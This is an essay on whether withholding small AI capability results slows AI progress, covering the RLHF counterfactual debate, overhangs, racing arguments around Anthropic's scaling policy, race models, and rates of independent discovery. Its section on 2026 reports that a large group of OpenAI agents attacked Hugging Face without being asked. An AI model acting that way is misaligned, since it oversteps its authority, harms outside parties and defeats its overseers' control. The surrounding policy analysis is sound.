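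Christiano traced the disagreement to a broader difference between them. He thought fundamentals mostly determine how technology develops, while Habryka thought more of it depends on chance and particular decisions. People who agree with Christiano will expect almost any withheld result to have a substitute, and one case is unlikely to change their minds.

### Claiming the credit but not the blame

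Habryka had a second complaint. People who worked on RLHF had told him that they were making a difference and that the work might well not happen without them. If that was true, they couldn't dismiss its effect on capabilities by saying that others would have done it. He also recalled Christiano arguing that RLHF couldn't be a major commercial bottleneck, because if it were, more capability researchers would have been working on it. He said he might be misremembering.

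Christiano answered that he had never thought RLHF wouldn't happen. He thought doing it earlier was valuable because it let people start on the next thing and could steer them towards a cleaner and more flexible method. He said his team had worked on it "before it was a big deal commercially", and that others would have done it later, when it mattered.

This answer is consistent if the benefits start before the harms. Suppose a safety team finishes a technique in 2019, companies begin to profit from it in 2022, and another group would have produced it in 2023 anyway. (The 2023 date is invented.) Alignment researchers get four extra years to work with the technique, but companies get only one extra year of profitable use. If the other group would have finished by 2022, companies get no extra years of profitable use.

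Christiano then conceded that most of the research meant to build on RLHF hadn't worked well on models like GPT-3 and had started working only later, which weakens this defence. He had expected some of it to work with much smaller models, and had underestimated the necessary size by a factor of about 100. He therefore thought the best argument against the work's impact was that alignment researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on approaches that suited smaller models.

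The researcher with the 1% saving can use this defence only if her saving is useful mainly to safety researchers. A frontier developer can benefit from the saving as soon as its engineers read the paper and get the change working.

### Sooner still counts

Another critic argued that Christiano's work on RLHF was neutral if people would have developed RLHF anyway, and harmful if they wouldn't have, because of its effect on capabilities. Christiano replied that harm has to be weighed against benefit, and that "doing things sooner matters a lot" even when they would have happened anyway. He thought that making things happen sooner was the main kind of effect that anything has in most of science and engineering.

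His reply applies to harm as well as benefit. If research does good mainly by being done early, it can also do harm by being done early. Even if someone else would eventually have made a discovery, making it sooner still has an effect, though a smaller one. Christiano accepted this about his own work and, in a footnote, guessed how much closer it had brought powerful AI.

The researcher's position therefore differs from that of Glover's weapons scientist, whose rival could take the same job on the same day. If the researcher withholds her result and no other group already has it, it will be unavailable for some time, even if only for a few weeks.

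I think Christiano's generalization is plausible for most findings. Its accuracy depends on how often discoveries recur and how long that takes, and researchers can measure both. The main exceptions are cases where the first version of an idea shapes what comes later. Christiano allowed for this when he said that doing things "in a different way" mattered too. Without RLHF, companies might have settled on cruder methods that were harder to adjust. A 1% saving is less likely to shape the field in this way, because developers can replace one training trick with a better one next year.

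Once another group finds her trick, the delay has no lasting effect unless the field lost something else in the meantime, such as a second discovery that depended on the first.

### Does the field make up the lost time?

Christiano's last argument was that avoiding RLHF would create an overhang, because people would underestimate AI for longer and then catch up abruptly once they realised their mistake. Similarly, if companies spent less on training now, they could increase their spending faster later. He said he would much rather the first transformative AI system cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion. He also believed that most of the effective safety work would happen when researchers had systems much closer to being dangerous. He expected these effects to "claw back most of the benefits of slowing down".

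The field can make up lost time when something else is also holding AI back. Suppose a dangerous system requires a new technique and a computing cluster that will take two more years to build. If withholding a result delays the technique from today until next year, the system arrives no later, because the cluster isn't ready. If it delays the technique by three years, the system arrives one year late, so the field has made up two of the three years. Capabilities also jump when someone finds the technique, because the cluster has been ready for a year.

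If the cluster already exists, the technique is the only obstacle, and the full three-year delay remains. The advance is still abrupt, but people have had three more years to prepare for it, so its abruptness doesn't make the delay useless. An abrupt advance may be worse than a gradual one that ends on the same date and still be better than one that ends three years earlier.

How quickly the field catches up also depends on what it lacks. Investors can change their minds about AI within weeks, but companies need years to build data centres and power stations. If low expectations stop companies from building them, some of the delay will remain after expectations rise. If companies build them anyway, for instance to serve other products, the field will have more spare capacity to use once the missing idea appears.

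ChatGPT is a good example of an overhang in people's expectations. Christiano thought it succeeded because language models could do more than people believed. Without ChatGPT, he thought, that gap would probably have closed when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT came out. If he was right, holding ChatGPT back would have delayed the public's change of mind by only a few months.

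Conjecture used a different example to argue that a gap can provide useful time. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* described chain-of-thought prompting, which means getting a model to write out its reasoning step by step. A small group of people around AI Dungeon, a text-based game that ran on language models, knew about this a few years before it became widely known. After that, laboratories trained models to reason this way, and the models' capabilities improved significantly. Conjecture thought the wait had "drastically slowed down progress", but the essay gave no figure, and a commenter asked why Conjecture believed this. The quick improvement afterwards shows that laboratories could exploit the idea rapidly, but it doesn't show how much of the lost time they made up.

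Another commenter on that essay, who worked at OpenAI, described when closing an overhang would be *obviously* good. It would have to be almost certain that someone would close it eventually, and closing it early would have to leave later progress unchanged. The second condition fails if impressive demonstrations attract extra money, or if extra time with better models leads to new ideas. Closing the overhang also wouldn't be obviously good if it were the last obstacle to AGI.

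The commenter illustrated this with an imaginary button. If AGI is due in exactly ten years, pressing the button produces five years of progress at once, followed by five years with none. Research then resumes, and AGI arrives in year ten as before. Safety researchers get five years to work with more advanced systems and lose nothing. Real discoveries aren't followed by a pause, and they can draw a great deal of money and attention to AI, as ChatGPT did.

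These are conditions for certainty, and closing an overhang could be good on balance without meeting them. When a critic pointed this out, the OpenAI commenter then claimed only that the benefit is *usually* much smaller than the harm of having less time. The critic asked for an argument for that too. I don't think either side showed how much of a typical delay the field makes up, and Christiano's "most" was also a judgement he didn't support with a calculation.

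The catch-up also depends on people choosing to rush. A reader of Christiano's post asked whether it would be better to avoid RLHF and then collectively decide not to hurry. That would preserve more of the delay, but companies that profit from moving first would have to agree to it. Christiano thought it "unrealistic and deeply unstable" to hope that RLHF would go unused because nobody had thought of it.

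The overhang argument gives the researcher little reason to publish a 1% saving. If she withholds it and someone else finds it later, training becomes 1% cheaper on that day, which is not an abrupt change. Her silence won't lead the public to underestimate AI either, because people judge chatbots by their answers and rarely know what the training cost. A hundred withheld savings could produce a noticeable jump if they came out together, but there is no obvious reason for separate groups to find them at the same time.

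## The view that restraint by one party cedes influence

Someone can accept that withholding a result delays AI a little and still think that withholding it is a mistake, because whoever holds back may lose influence over how others build AI. AI companies have made this argument in the most detail, but about whole research programmes rather than single results.

Anthropic gave one version of this view in its 2023 *Core views on AI safety*. It thought the most serious safety problems might appear only in systems close to human ability, and that some safety methods work only on large models. Buying access to another company's model wouldn't be enough, because much of the research involves retraining models and examining their inner workings. The most careful researchers would be studying the wrong systems if they stayed far behind the frontier.

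According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if its models were about to reach a new level of danger before adequate protections were ready. The company dropped that promise in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* relayed an executive's explanation that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

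On this view, a careful developer that pauses while its rivals continue at the same speed falls behind. Its researchers no longer work with the most capable systems, good candidates go elsewhere, and officials and competitors pay less attention to its views. Anthropic argued that the developers with the weakest protections would then "set the pace", and that the pause could leave the world less safe. The argument is a forecast, since the company conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen".

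Under version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top research teams. If Anthropic has such a model and no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. If all the competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until it matches their precautions. The policy does not commit Anthropic to delay if rivals are close and some of them are careless.

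### Influence from the front and from behind

When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it reviewed what the original policy had achieved. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and California, New York and the European Union had begun to require frontier developers to publish such documents. Anthropic had also hoped that a model crossing a preset danger threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. This mostly didn't happen, because tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold.

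Anthropic itself reported these successes, and influence can be replaceable too, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind might have written similar frameworks anyway. But if Anthropic's account is right, it influenced its rivals without having the strongest public model, which counts against a strict version of the argument in which only the leader has influence. OpenAI had that model, GPT-4, when Anthropic published its policy in September 2023.

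*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes one way a company can influence its competitors. When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He wrote that once a few have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He thought this pressure works best for the leading company but works to some extent for others. He admitted that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

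A developer can also lose influence by giving up a promise. Changing its promises may help it keep its place, but fewer people may believe the next one. Zvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and asked why anyone else should make a promise that Anthropic couldn't keep. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that the company's leaders gave investors and staff the impression that it wouldn't push the frontier, and that it later released models that did.

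Developers also have a financial reason to believe that they must stay ahead. In *Anthropic*, a page of notes on the company's 2023 statement, Matuschak complained that the statement didn't discuss the incentives of founders, funders and employees, who would all gain from going faster. These incentives don't make the argument wrong, but they are a reason to ask for more evidence than the companies have offered.

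### Would rivals carry on regardless?

The argument assumes that rivals move at the same speed whatever the careful developer does. A critic in a 2023 online discussion distrusted this kind of reasoning because it relies on overconfident claims about what others would have done. An additional serious competitor encourages investment and shows other companies that they can compete. The critic guessed that Anthropic's existence had brought powerful AI three to five months closer, mostly by pushing OpenAI to release ChatGPT and GPT-4 sooner.

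A defender of careful AI companies replied that releasing a product a few months early needn't bring powerful AI forward by the same amount. Like Christiano, the defender thought GPT-4 would soon have impressed people even if OpenAI had held ChatGPT back. Neither the critic nor the defender had measured the effect. But if competition speeds rivals up at all, a developer that slows down falls less far behind than people making the argument assume, because its rivals have less reason to hurry.

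Even if rivals do carry on, racing them may be the wrong response. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, compared three simple games in *Let’s think about slowing down AI* (2022). Two players each decide whether to build. In an arms race, building costs 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes the other's 10 units. In what Grace called a suicide race, any building at all destroys both players' 10 units. In the third game there is a 50% chance of that destruction, and otherwise the arms race rules apply. Her rules give one player these expected payoffs:

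| Game | Neither builds | Only this player builds | Only the rival builds | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms race | 0 | +9 | −10 | −1 |
| Suicide race | 0 | −11 | −10 | −11 |
| 50% chance of destruction | 0 | −1 | −10 | −6 |

Whatever the rival does, building is the better choice in the arms race and the worse one in the suicide race. With a 50% chance of destruction, each player does best to copy the rival, so two players who can talk have good reason to agree not to build. The payoffs are invented, but they show that "others are building it" justifies joining in only if the chance of disaster is low enough.

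Grace also made a model in which each player divides its effort between safety and capabilities. In one example, the rival puts everything into capabilities and is a little more likely than the first player to waste a good outcome. If the first player puts everything into safety, its chance of finishing first falls from 50% to zero. Focusing entirely on safety is still its best choice, because half of its safety work carries over to the rival and makes the likely winner much safer.

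She said her models probably weren't very good and claimed only that the answer depends on many details. The most important detail here is how much safety work carries over from developers that are behind to those in the lead. Anthropic's argument holds only if a developer that has fallen far behind can no longer do much safety work that the leaders would want to use.

### What rivals know about each other

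Secrecy also affects what rivals know about each other's progress. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI in which this knowledge is dangerous. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and some maximum, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works, and if the AI doesn't work there is a disaster. A team that cuts its safety by 0.1 therefore adds 0.1 to its score, but if it wins, the chance of disaster is ten percentage points higher.

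Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. If e is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster, and if e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins. In the model, the teams settle into a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

For two teams with an e of 1 and a μ of 2, the paper's formulas give no risk of disaster if neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability, because a team that knows it is weak cuts corners on safety. The risk is 42% if both teams know both capabilities, because a leader with a close rival cuts corners too.

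Full information can be safer than private information. When e and μ are both 0.5, teams mind losing less and cutting corners matters more to who wins. The risk is then 50% with no information, 78% with private information and 67% with full information. Having no information was the safest case throughout, but Armstrong and colleagues warned that secrecy can hinder the trust that teams need to reach agreements.

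In this model, "knowledge" means knowing how far along each team is, not knowing how to train an AI system. A university paper on a 1% saving contains almost no information about how close any developer is to powerful AI, so publishing it would barely change the risk in this way.

The paper could still affect the race by changing the teams' capabilities. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the leading team's safety level equals its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. A published trick that helps every team equally doesn't change the lead, so it doesn't change the risk. If e is 1 and the lead is 0.30, a trick that adds 0.01 to a team's capability raises the leader's safety level from 30% to 31% if only the leader uses it, and lowers it to 29% if only the second team does.

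The model supports the idea that a lead gives a developer room to be careful. It can't show that the lead should belong to a careful developer, because all its teams have the same preferences and differ only in capability. It also leaves out calendar time, so it doesn't count delay as a benefit.

Adding competitors makes the race more dangerous in most versions of the model. In the first example, with no information, adding a third team raises the risk from zero to 33%. This fits the critic's suspicion that entering a race to make it safer also changes how the others behave.

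### Holding back in 2026

Some developers did hold back in 2026, after a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July without being asked. OpenAI said in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. At the end of August, Anthropic said it had paused for several weeks some of its riskier training environments, the simulated settings in which models learn by trial and error. In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models.

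Neither company clearly lost its position because of the August pauses. On 17 September, Karpf (2026) wrote that Anthropic was "currently winning that AI race" in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, which argues that Amodei shouldn't have so much power. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thought other companies would struggle to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI. These are only two commentators' impressions. The two leaders also paused at about the same time, so neither gave the other much chance to pull ahead, and a few weeks is much shorter than the kind of pause that Anthropic's argument is about.

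Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that the industry must slow down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because of incidents like the attack on Hugging Face. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators access like an employee's, that companies in democratic countries agree to limit the pace of progress, and that governments seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to admitting evaluators, which probably won't put a developer far behind, since evaluators can watch training without slowing it. Amodei wanted companies to slow down together so that developers could gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

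OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also agreed with Amodei. But according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk thought research was unlikely to slow and suggested that companies could withhold new capabilities from public release. Alberto reported that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI.

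One company's public commitment therefore led its main rival to make a matching promise almost at once, though the rival did not promise to train more slowly. In November Amodei wrote that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. He also claimed that it had often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. If that is true, and Karpf was right about who was winning, then Anthropic has held back without losing its place. But restraint is easier for a leader, and a company that held back and failed would attract less attention.

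### From a whole programme to one result

Amodei's public commitment could influence Altman because Altman could see it. If the university researcher says nothing about her 1% saving, nobody can see her restraint and match it, so she can't gain influence that way. Whether she loses any depends on what happens to the result.

A developer can withhold a result from publication without falling behind, because it can still use the result in its own models. In the same 2023 statement that argued for staying near the frontier, Anthropic said that it generally doesn't publish its capability research, to avoid speeding up progress in capabilities. It still uses that research in the models it studies.

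Suppose a careful developer and its only serious rival each have 100 units of effective compute, and the careful one finds a 1% saving. Rounded to the nearest unit, they then have:

| What the careful developer does | Its own effective compute | The rival's at first | The rival's after rediscovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes and uses the saving | 101 | 101 | 101 |
| Uses it without publishing | 101 | 100 | 101 |
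| Neither publishes nor uses it | 100 | 100 | 101 |

A careful developer that uses the saving without publishing it has an advantage until its rival finds the same saving, and publishing would give that advantage away. The argument about influence therefore supports keeping results private when the developer uses them itself, unless the credit for publishing attracts good staff or persuades rivals to share their findings too.

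If the developer shelves the saving, it stays level with its rival at first, as it would have by publishing, but neither company's models improve. The developer falls behind only when the rival finds the saving, and it can then start using the saving itself. So if the rival finds it quickly, shelving the result delays progress at the frontier only briefly and puts the developer at very little disadvantage.

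A 1% disadvantage is too small for job candidates or officials to notice, but in a close race it could occasionally decide who releases a model first. People who count tiny accelerations because they might change the outcome should also count tiny losses of position. The argument is much stronger when the restraint is habitual, because a developer that declined a hundred savings of 1%, all of which its rivals used, would fall far behind.

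Not doing the work has a similar effect to shelving the result, except that the developer can't start using the saving at short notice if a rival finds it. If its engineers spend the time on safety research instead, the developer might even gain influence.

Musk's suggestion involves a different kind of restraint. A company that keeps a new model from the public loses sales and attention, but its engineers can still use the model to build the next one. Anthropic similarly kept the first version of its chatbot Claude for safety research in 2022, and began deploying it only after publicly available models had come closer to matching it. Anthropic's later success suggests that a developer can recover from giving up an early product launch, which is a far larger sacrifice than giving up one 1% saving.

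The university researcher doesn't work for any of the competing developers, so she has no lead to lose. Grace objected to people who say that "we" might fall behind without specifying who "we" are. If the researcher publishes, every developer that adopts her change gets about the same percentage saving, so their order stays roughly the same. Withholding the result would put careful developers at a disadvantage only if they were more likely than careless ones to read her paper or use it well.

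She could avoid that problem by telling only a developer she trusts. That developer would gain about 1% on its rivals, and she might get a job or a hearing for her views on safety. But if the developer is already in the lead, the frontier would advance just as fast as if she had published.

If she tells nobody, she gives up credit, and perhaps a job offer and the influence that comes with it. Amodei's account of recruitment suggests how this could matter, because companies listen when someone they wanted to hire explains why she turned them down. A tested training improvement would make her more attractive to those companies. But she could impress them in other ways, and describing the improvement in a job interview would give it to a developer.

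Withholding results cedes more influence if many people do it. Grace discussed an argument by the writer Scott Alexander that criticism of AI progress mostly discourages the friendliest and most careful companies, so reckless ones build advanced AI first. Similarly, if only researchers who worry about AI withhold their capability results, the jobs and reputations those results bring could go to people who worry less. One missing paper would hardly affect who gets them, but a researcher who withheld everything she found would have little to show an employer or a government committee.

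## How often a result goes unfound when its discoverer stays silent

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 discoveries and inventions that more than one person had made independently. The sociologist of science Robert Merton had collected 261 by 1961. Merton (1963) wrote in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that people had been rediscovering the idea of independent discovery itself for at least a century and a half.

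Stanford law professor Mark Lemley concluded from such lists, in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2011), that two or more independent teams had produced almost all significant new technologies at nearly the same time. Eight people developed steamboats, for example, including Robert Fulton, who got the credit. Lemley thought that inventors respond to the same demand, that a cheaper component can make an old idea practical for everyone at once, and that most inventions are small steps from what a field already knows. All of this seems to apply to AI, and if almost everything has a second inventor, the university researcher's 1% saving probably does too.

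But a list of discoveries made by more than one person can't show how often this happens. A list of 150 would look the same whether researchers had made 300 discoveries in total, a rate of 50%, or 150,000, a rate of 0.1%. Merton described a similar gap in the evidence. He wrote that historians know who solved a problem but usually not how many others worked on it and failed.

Lemley also cited evidence that 90% to 98% of modern patent lawsuits are against independent inventors rather than copiers. This evidence has the same weakness, because it describes only the people patent owners sue and doesn't show how many patented inventions nobody else ever reinvented.

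### Counting the discoveries made only once

A survey can include projects that nobody duplicated. In spring 1966, Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 American academics in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. He reported in *Competition in Science* (1974) that more than 60% had lost a discovery to another scientist at least once, but a career contains many projects. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reports that only 1.2% said someone had already beaten them to their current project.

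Matt Clancy, an economist who reviews research on innovation, doubled this to about 2.5%, since the average project would have been half finished. The two answers are reasonably consistent, because a scientist who completes 40 projects, each with a 2.5% chance of being beaten, has a 64% chance of being beaten on at least one. Both answers depend on the scientists' own judgement of whether a rival had found the same thing.

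Structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, keep better records. Journals require them to deposit each structure before publication in the Protein Data Bank, which usually keeps it confidential for two to six months, until the paper appears. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used the deposits to find races, in which teams finished the same structure without seeing each other's results. About 5% of projects from 1999 to 2017 (3,279 of 67,297) were in these races. A team's chance of being scooped while it waited for publication was about 3%. Clancy counts proteins instead of projects and reports that more than one team independently found 2.9% of them.

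In 2005, competing teams at the Scripps Research Institute and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) both solved the structure of Toll-like receptor 3, an immune-system protein. An earlier version of Hill and Stein (2020) gives the release dates as 28 June for Scripps and 2 August for the NIH. If Scripps had kept quiet, everyone else would have waited five more weeks for the structure.

Scientists overestimate how often such races happen. The 822 structural biologists surveyed by Hill and Stein put their chance of being scooped between submission and publication at 27%, nine times the measured figure. Worry about rivals also seems to have grown. In *For Money or Glory?*, Hong and Walsh (2008) compared part of Hagstrom's survey with one from 1998 and found that the share of scientists at least slightly worried about being beaten had risen from 64% to 74%. A researcher who feels sure that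 somebody is about to publish her training trick may also be overestimating the chance.

Other methods give a wide range of rates:

- Painter and colleagues looked for technical words that were new to evolutionary medicine, usually a sign that someone had borrowed a concept from another field. Of 3,488 new words that later papers used again, more than one paper had introduced 197 in the same year, which is 5.6%. Clancy thinks 2% to 3% is more realistic, because one author may have written several of the papers.
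- Michaël Bikard looked for pairs of papers that other scientists habitually cite side by side. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist*, he describes a set of 10,927 such pairs. The database he searched, PubMed, has 29.3 million papers, so that is about four pairs per 10,000 papers.
- Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds counted 1,329 American patent interferences decided between 1998 and 2014. An interference was a procedure for settling which of two applicants had invented something first. Clancy compared these with 6.3 million successful applications and got 0.02%.

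The two lowest figures leave out many duplicates. Bikard's method can detect a pair only if each paper has at least five citations and the full text is available for at least three papers that cite both. If one PubMed paper in ten could meet these conditions, the rate would be about 0.4%, and if only one in 100 could, it would be nearly 4%. Interferences cover only applicants who claimed the same invention at about the same time, so they miss inventors who found an existing patent and gave up.

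Clancy therefore also looked at how often examiners later used a patent to reject someone else's application as not new. In a sample of 1.4 million patents, this happened to roughly 14% within about ten years. He estimated that at most 57% of these rejections were serious enough to block the application, which leaves about 8% of patents, or 0.8% a year. He put little weight on this figure because some of those applicants may have been adapting a patent they had read.

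Patent records also offer some evidence about secrecy. The American patent office used to keep applications private until it granted them, which could take years. It later began publishing most of them after 18 months. Lück and colleagues found that earlier publication led to 5% to 15% fewer later applications that overlapped with pending ones. Some inventors had evidently been repeating work because they couldn't see it, although most of the overlap had other causes.

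### Twenty years at 2% or 3%

Clancy considered what would happen if a discoverer dropped an idea altogether. He supposed that somebody else would have a 2% to 3% chance of publishing it in any given year. At those rates, the chance that the idea is still unpublished after 20 years is between 54% (0.97^20) and 67% (0.98^20). At 10% a year, it falls to 12%.

The same calculation works for shorter periods, which matter more for a training trick that may be obsolete in a few years:

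| Chance of rediscovery each year | Still unfound after 2 years | Still unfound after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.8% | 98% |
| 2% | 96% | 67% |
| 3% | 94% | 54% |
| 10% | 81% | 12% |
| 25% | 56% | 0.3% |

The yearly rate is less certain than it looks in this table, because the two studies report similar percentages for very different lengths of time. Hagstrom's figure covers a whole project. Clancy assumed a project takes one year, but noted that if it takes two, the chance that an idea stays unfound for 20 years rises to between 74% and 82%. Hill and Stein's 3% covers only the wait for publication. If that wait is six months, the yearly rate is about 6% and the chance of 20 years without rediscovery falls to 30%. If it is two months, the yearly rate is about 17% and the chance falls to 3%.

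The higher rates probably exaggerate the chance of rediscovery over 20 years, because rivals tend to finish close together. Two laboratories may start on a protein in the same year because a new method has just made it solvable. If both give up, it may be a long time before anyone tries again. Clancy acknowledged that his calculation assumes a constant rate and that the real rate could rise or fall. A missed discovery may become easier to make as people fill in the knowledge around it, or harder as the field moves on.

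His calculation also gives every idea the same chance of being found again. Suppose instead that a tenth of ideas have a 20% chance each year and the rest have a 1% chance. The average is still 2.9%, but 74% of ideas would stay unfound for 20 years, compared with 56% if every idea had the average chance. The likelier tenth accounts for most of the rediscoveries, so the average overstates the chance for the other ideas.

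Wars have occasionally separated scientists long enough to compare what each side found alone. During the First World War, journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, whose study Clancy describes, found that the share of citations going to the other side's papers fell by 85%. The titles of the two sides' papers also became less alike with each year of the war. If most discoveries were ready to be made by whoever was working on the problem, one might expect the two sides to have kept finding the same things. But titles are a rough measure of results, and the war probably gave scientists on each side different problems to work on.

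In 1990, near the end of the Cold War, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis told the *New York Times* that a problem had stumped him for 20 years and that nobody he asked in America could help. Soviet mathematicians turned out to have done a lot of work on such problems. However, Borjas and Doran found little change in the number of American mathematics papers, or in how often others cited them, after the Soviet Union collapsed and its results became easier to get. Clancy suggested that the most important ideas might already have crossed the border, or that both sides had found them independently.

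### Famous inventions and small improvements

Important ideas seem to attract more people. Hill and Stein explain in *Race to the Bottom* that the projects with the most scientific potential attract the most entrants. Clancy reports that the two predicted how many citations a protein's structure would earn from facts available before work began, such as whether the protein occurs in humans. More teams worked on proteins with higher predicted citations, and the most popular group of proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group.

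In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Brian Potter (2025), who writes about the history of technology, tried to measure how often more than one person arrives at the same major invention. He started with about 190 inventions from 1800 to 1970 on a Wikipedia timeline, including those with only one inventor. For 105 of them (55%), he found that at least one other person had described a workable version or made a serious attempt to build one. For 72 (38%), more than one person had succeeded or nearly succeeded. He tried to exclude copies, such as Thomas Hancock's process for hardening rubber, which Hancock developed after taking apart a sample of Charles Goodyear's rubber.

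These rates are high but well short of Lemley's "almost all", and they cover long periods. Potter counted a 1926 patent for something like a transistor, although Bell Labs built its device about two decades later and the earlier inventor almost certainly couldn't have built a working version with the materials of the time. Samuel Morse began work on the telegraph in 1832, apparently unaware of an 1804 proposal and two working attempts that followed it.

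Potter noted that his rate was much higher than any of Clancy's and thought the importance of the inventions was probably part of the reason. The length of time may also be part of it. At Clancy's 2% to 3% a year, between 33% and 46% of ideas would have a second discoverer within 20 years, and Potter's 38% lies in that range. His count may therefore not imply a yearly rate much above Clancy's, though the time separating the inventions he studied from their rivals varied widely.

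Clancy concluded that there is a lot of redundancy in the most important ideas, "but not in the details". A training change that saves 1% of compute is a detail. Few people would look for it to become famous, and no historian would record that two groups had found it. Potter remarked that the less important inventions mostly don't get written about. On this evidence, withholding a small result may delay that exact result longer than withholding a famous one would.

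A small result may still be easy to find. Merton described routine problems as the "small change" of science, sure to be solved once a scientist seriously works on them. How soon someone else finds such a result depends almost entirely on whether anybody tries. An engineer may find a withheld training trick within months if it is in a part of training that engineers check regularly, but it may go unfound for years if it is in a part that everybody copies from older code without thinking.

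How she found the saving is therefore useful evidence about whether others will find it too. Lemley wrote that when an invention really has only one inventor, the reason is often an accident or a mistake in an experiment. She should expect others to find the saving if it came from testing the obvious next setting, but much less so if it came from a bug that improved the results.

Withholding a trick may make no difference even if nobody else finds it. The studies above count duplicates, which works well in structural biology because a protein has one right structure. Hill and Stein contrast this with economics, where two papers on the minimum wage can ask the same question and still differ a great deal in method and setting. Training is more like economics in this respect, since a developer wants a lower bill and doesn't care which change produces it.

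Suppose her trick works by stopping the model from overshooting early in training, and another group prevents the same overshooting with a different optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the model. Her trick would then save nothing extra for a developer using the new optimiser, though it could still be combined with an unrelated saving. If each year brings a 10% chance of exact rediscovery and, independently, a 30% chance of a substitute like this, the chance of having neither after two years is about 40%. If only exact rediscovery counted, the chance of not having it would be 81%. The rates are invented, but they show how much we can overstate the effect of silence by considering only exact rediscovery.

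### Machine learning is crowded and fast

These studies are about mathematics and the natural sciences, except for the patent counts, which cover every industry, and Potter's list, which stops in 1970. Rediscovery should be more common in machine learning. Many groups train similar models on similar chips, often starting from the same public code, so they share inefficiencies. Companies also pay engineers to look for savings, whereas few people are paid to look for a missing theorem.

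Experiments are also quicker. Suppose a project takes four months instead of a year and has Clancy's 2% to 3% chance of being beaten. The yearly rate is then 6% to 9%, and the chance that the result is still unfound after two years is 83% to 89%. If the field is also so crowded that each four-month project has a 10% chance of being beaten, the yearly rate is 27% and the chance that the result is still unfound after two years is 53%. These figures are extrapolations from other sciences, but they suggest that a small result could stay unfound for as long as it is useful, even in a fast and fairly crowded field.

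Counting similar machine learning papers would probably underestimate how often teams pursue the same result. Researchers in the field post preprints quickly, and a team that sees its idea in another team's preprint may drop the project or change it. Hill and Stein found this among structural biologists who had not yet deposited their structures when a rival published. Those teams took 1.4 years longer to deposit than teams scooped later, and wrote more about what the protein does. A reader of the final papers might not realise that both teams had been after the same result.

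The Protein Data Bank solved this problem by recording researchers' finished work before they could see a rival's. The closest equivalent in machine learning would be the large developers' experiment logs. Someone could compare two companies' logs to count how many of one company's small savings the other had also found, and how much later, but companies have obvious reasons not to allow this.

Some large results in machine learning have appeared close together. On 30 November 2022, researchers at Google posted a paper on speculative decoding, which speeds up a large model's text generation by having a small model draft several words that the large model then checks all at once. A DeepMind team posted essentially the same method nine weeks later, on 2 February 2023. Both groups belonged to Alphabet, so they may not have been wholly independent.

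On 20 January 2025, two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, released the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5. Both companies had used reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. OpenAI had announced its reasoning model o1 four months earlier, so rivals knew that something of the kind would work, as Shockley had known about the transistor.

These cases have the same problem as Ogburn and Thomas's list, because people remember them for the coincidence. Both also concern large gains that many laboratories wanted, which are the gains most likely to have several discoverers. They show that two discoveries of the same machine learning result can come nine weeks apart, or at the same time, but they provide very little evidence about a 1% saving.

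### When AI systems do the searching

Automated research could change the rate most for minor results. The agent AlphaEvolve found Google's 1% saving in training time, and such a change suits automation because a computer can measure whether it worked. Engineers may ignore a dozen dull parts of the training code because a 1% gain in any one of them isn't worth a week of their work. An agent can search those parts using less of their time, so more small gains become worth looking for.

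If agents make ten times as many independent attempts as people do now, a 2.5% yearly chance of rediscovery becomes 22%, and the chance that a result is still unfound after two years falls from 95% to 60%. But a thousand copies of one model don't make a thousand independent attempts. If the model readily proposes her trick, every developer that uses it could have the trick within weeks. If its training has left it prone to miss the trick, as the engineers who wrote the code did, running it more often will raise the chance of rediscovery very little.

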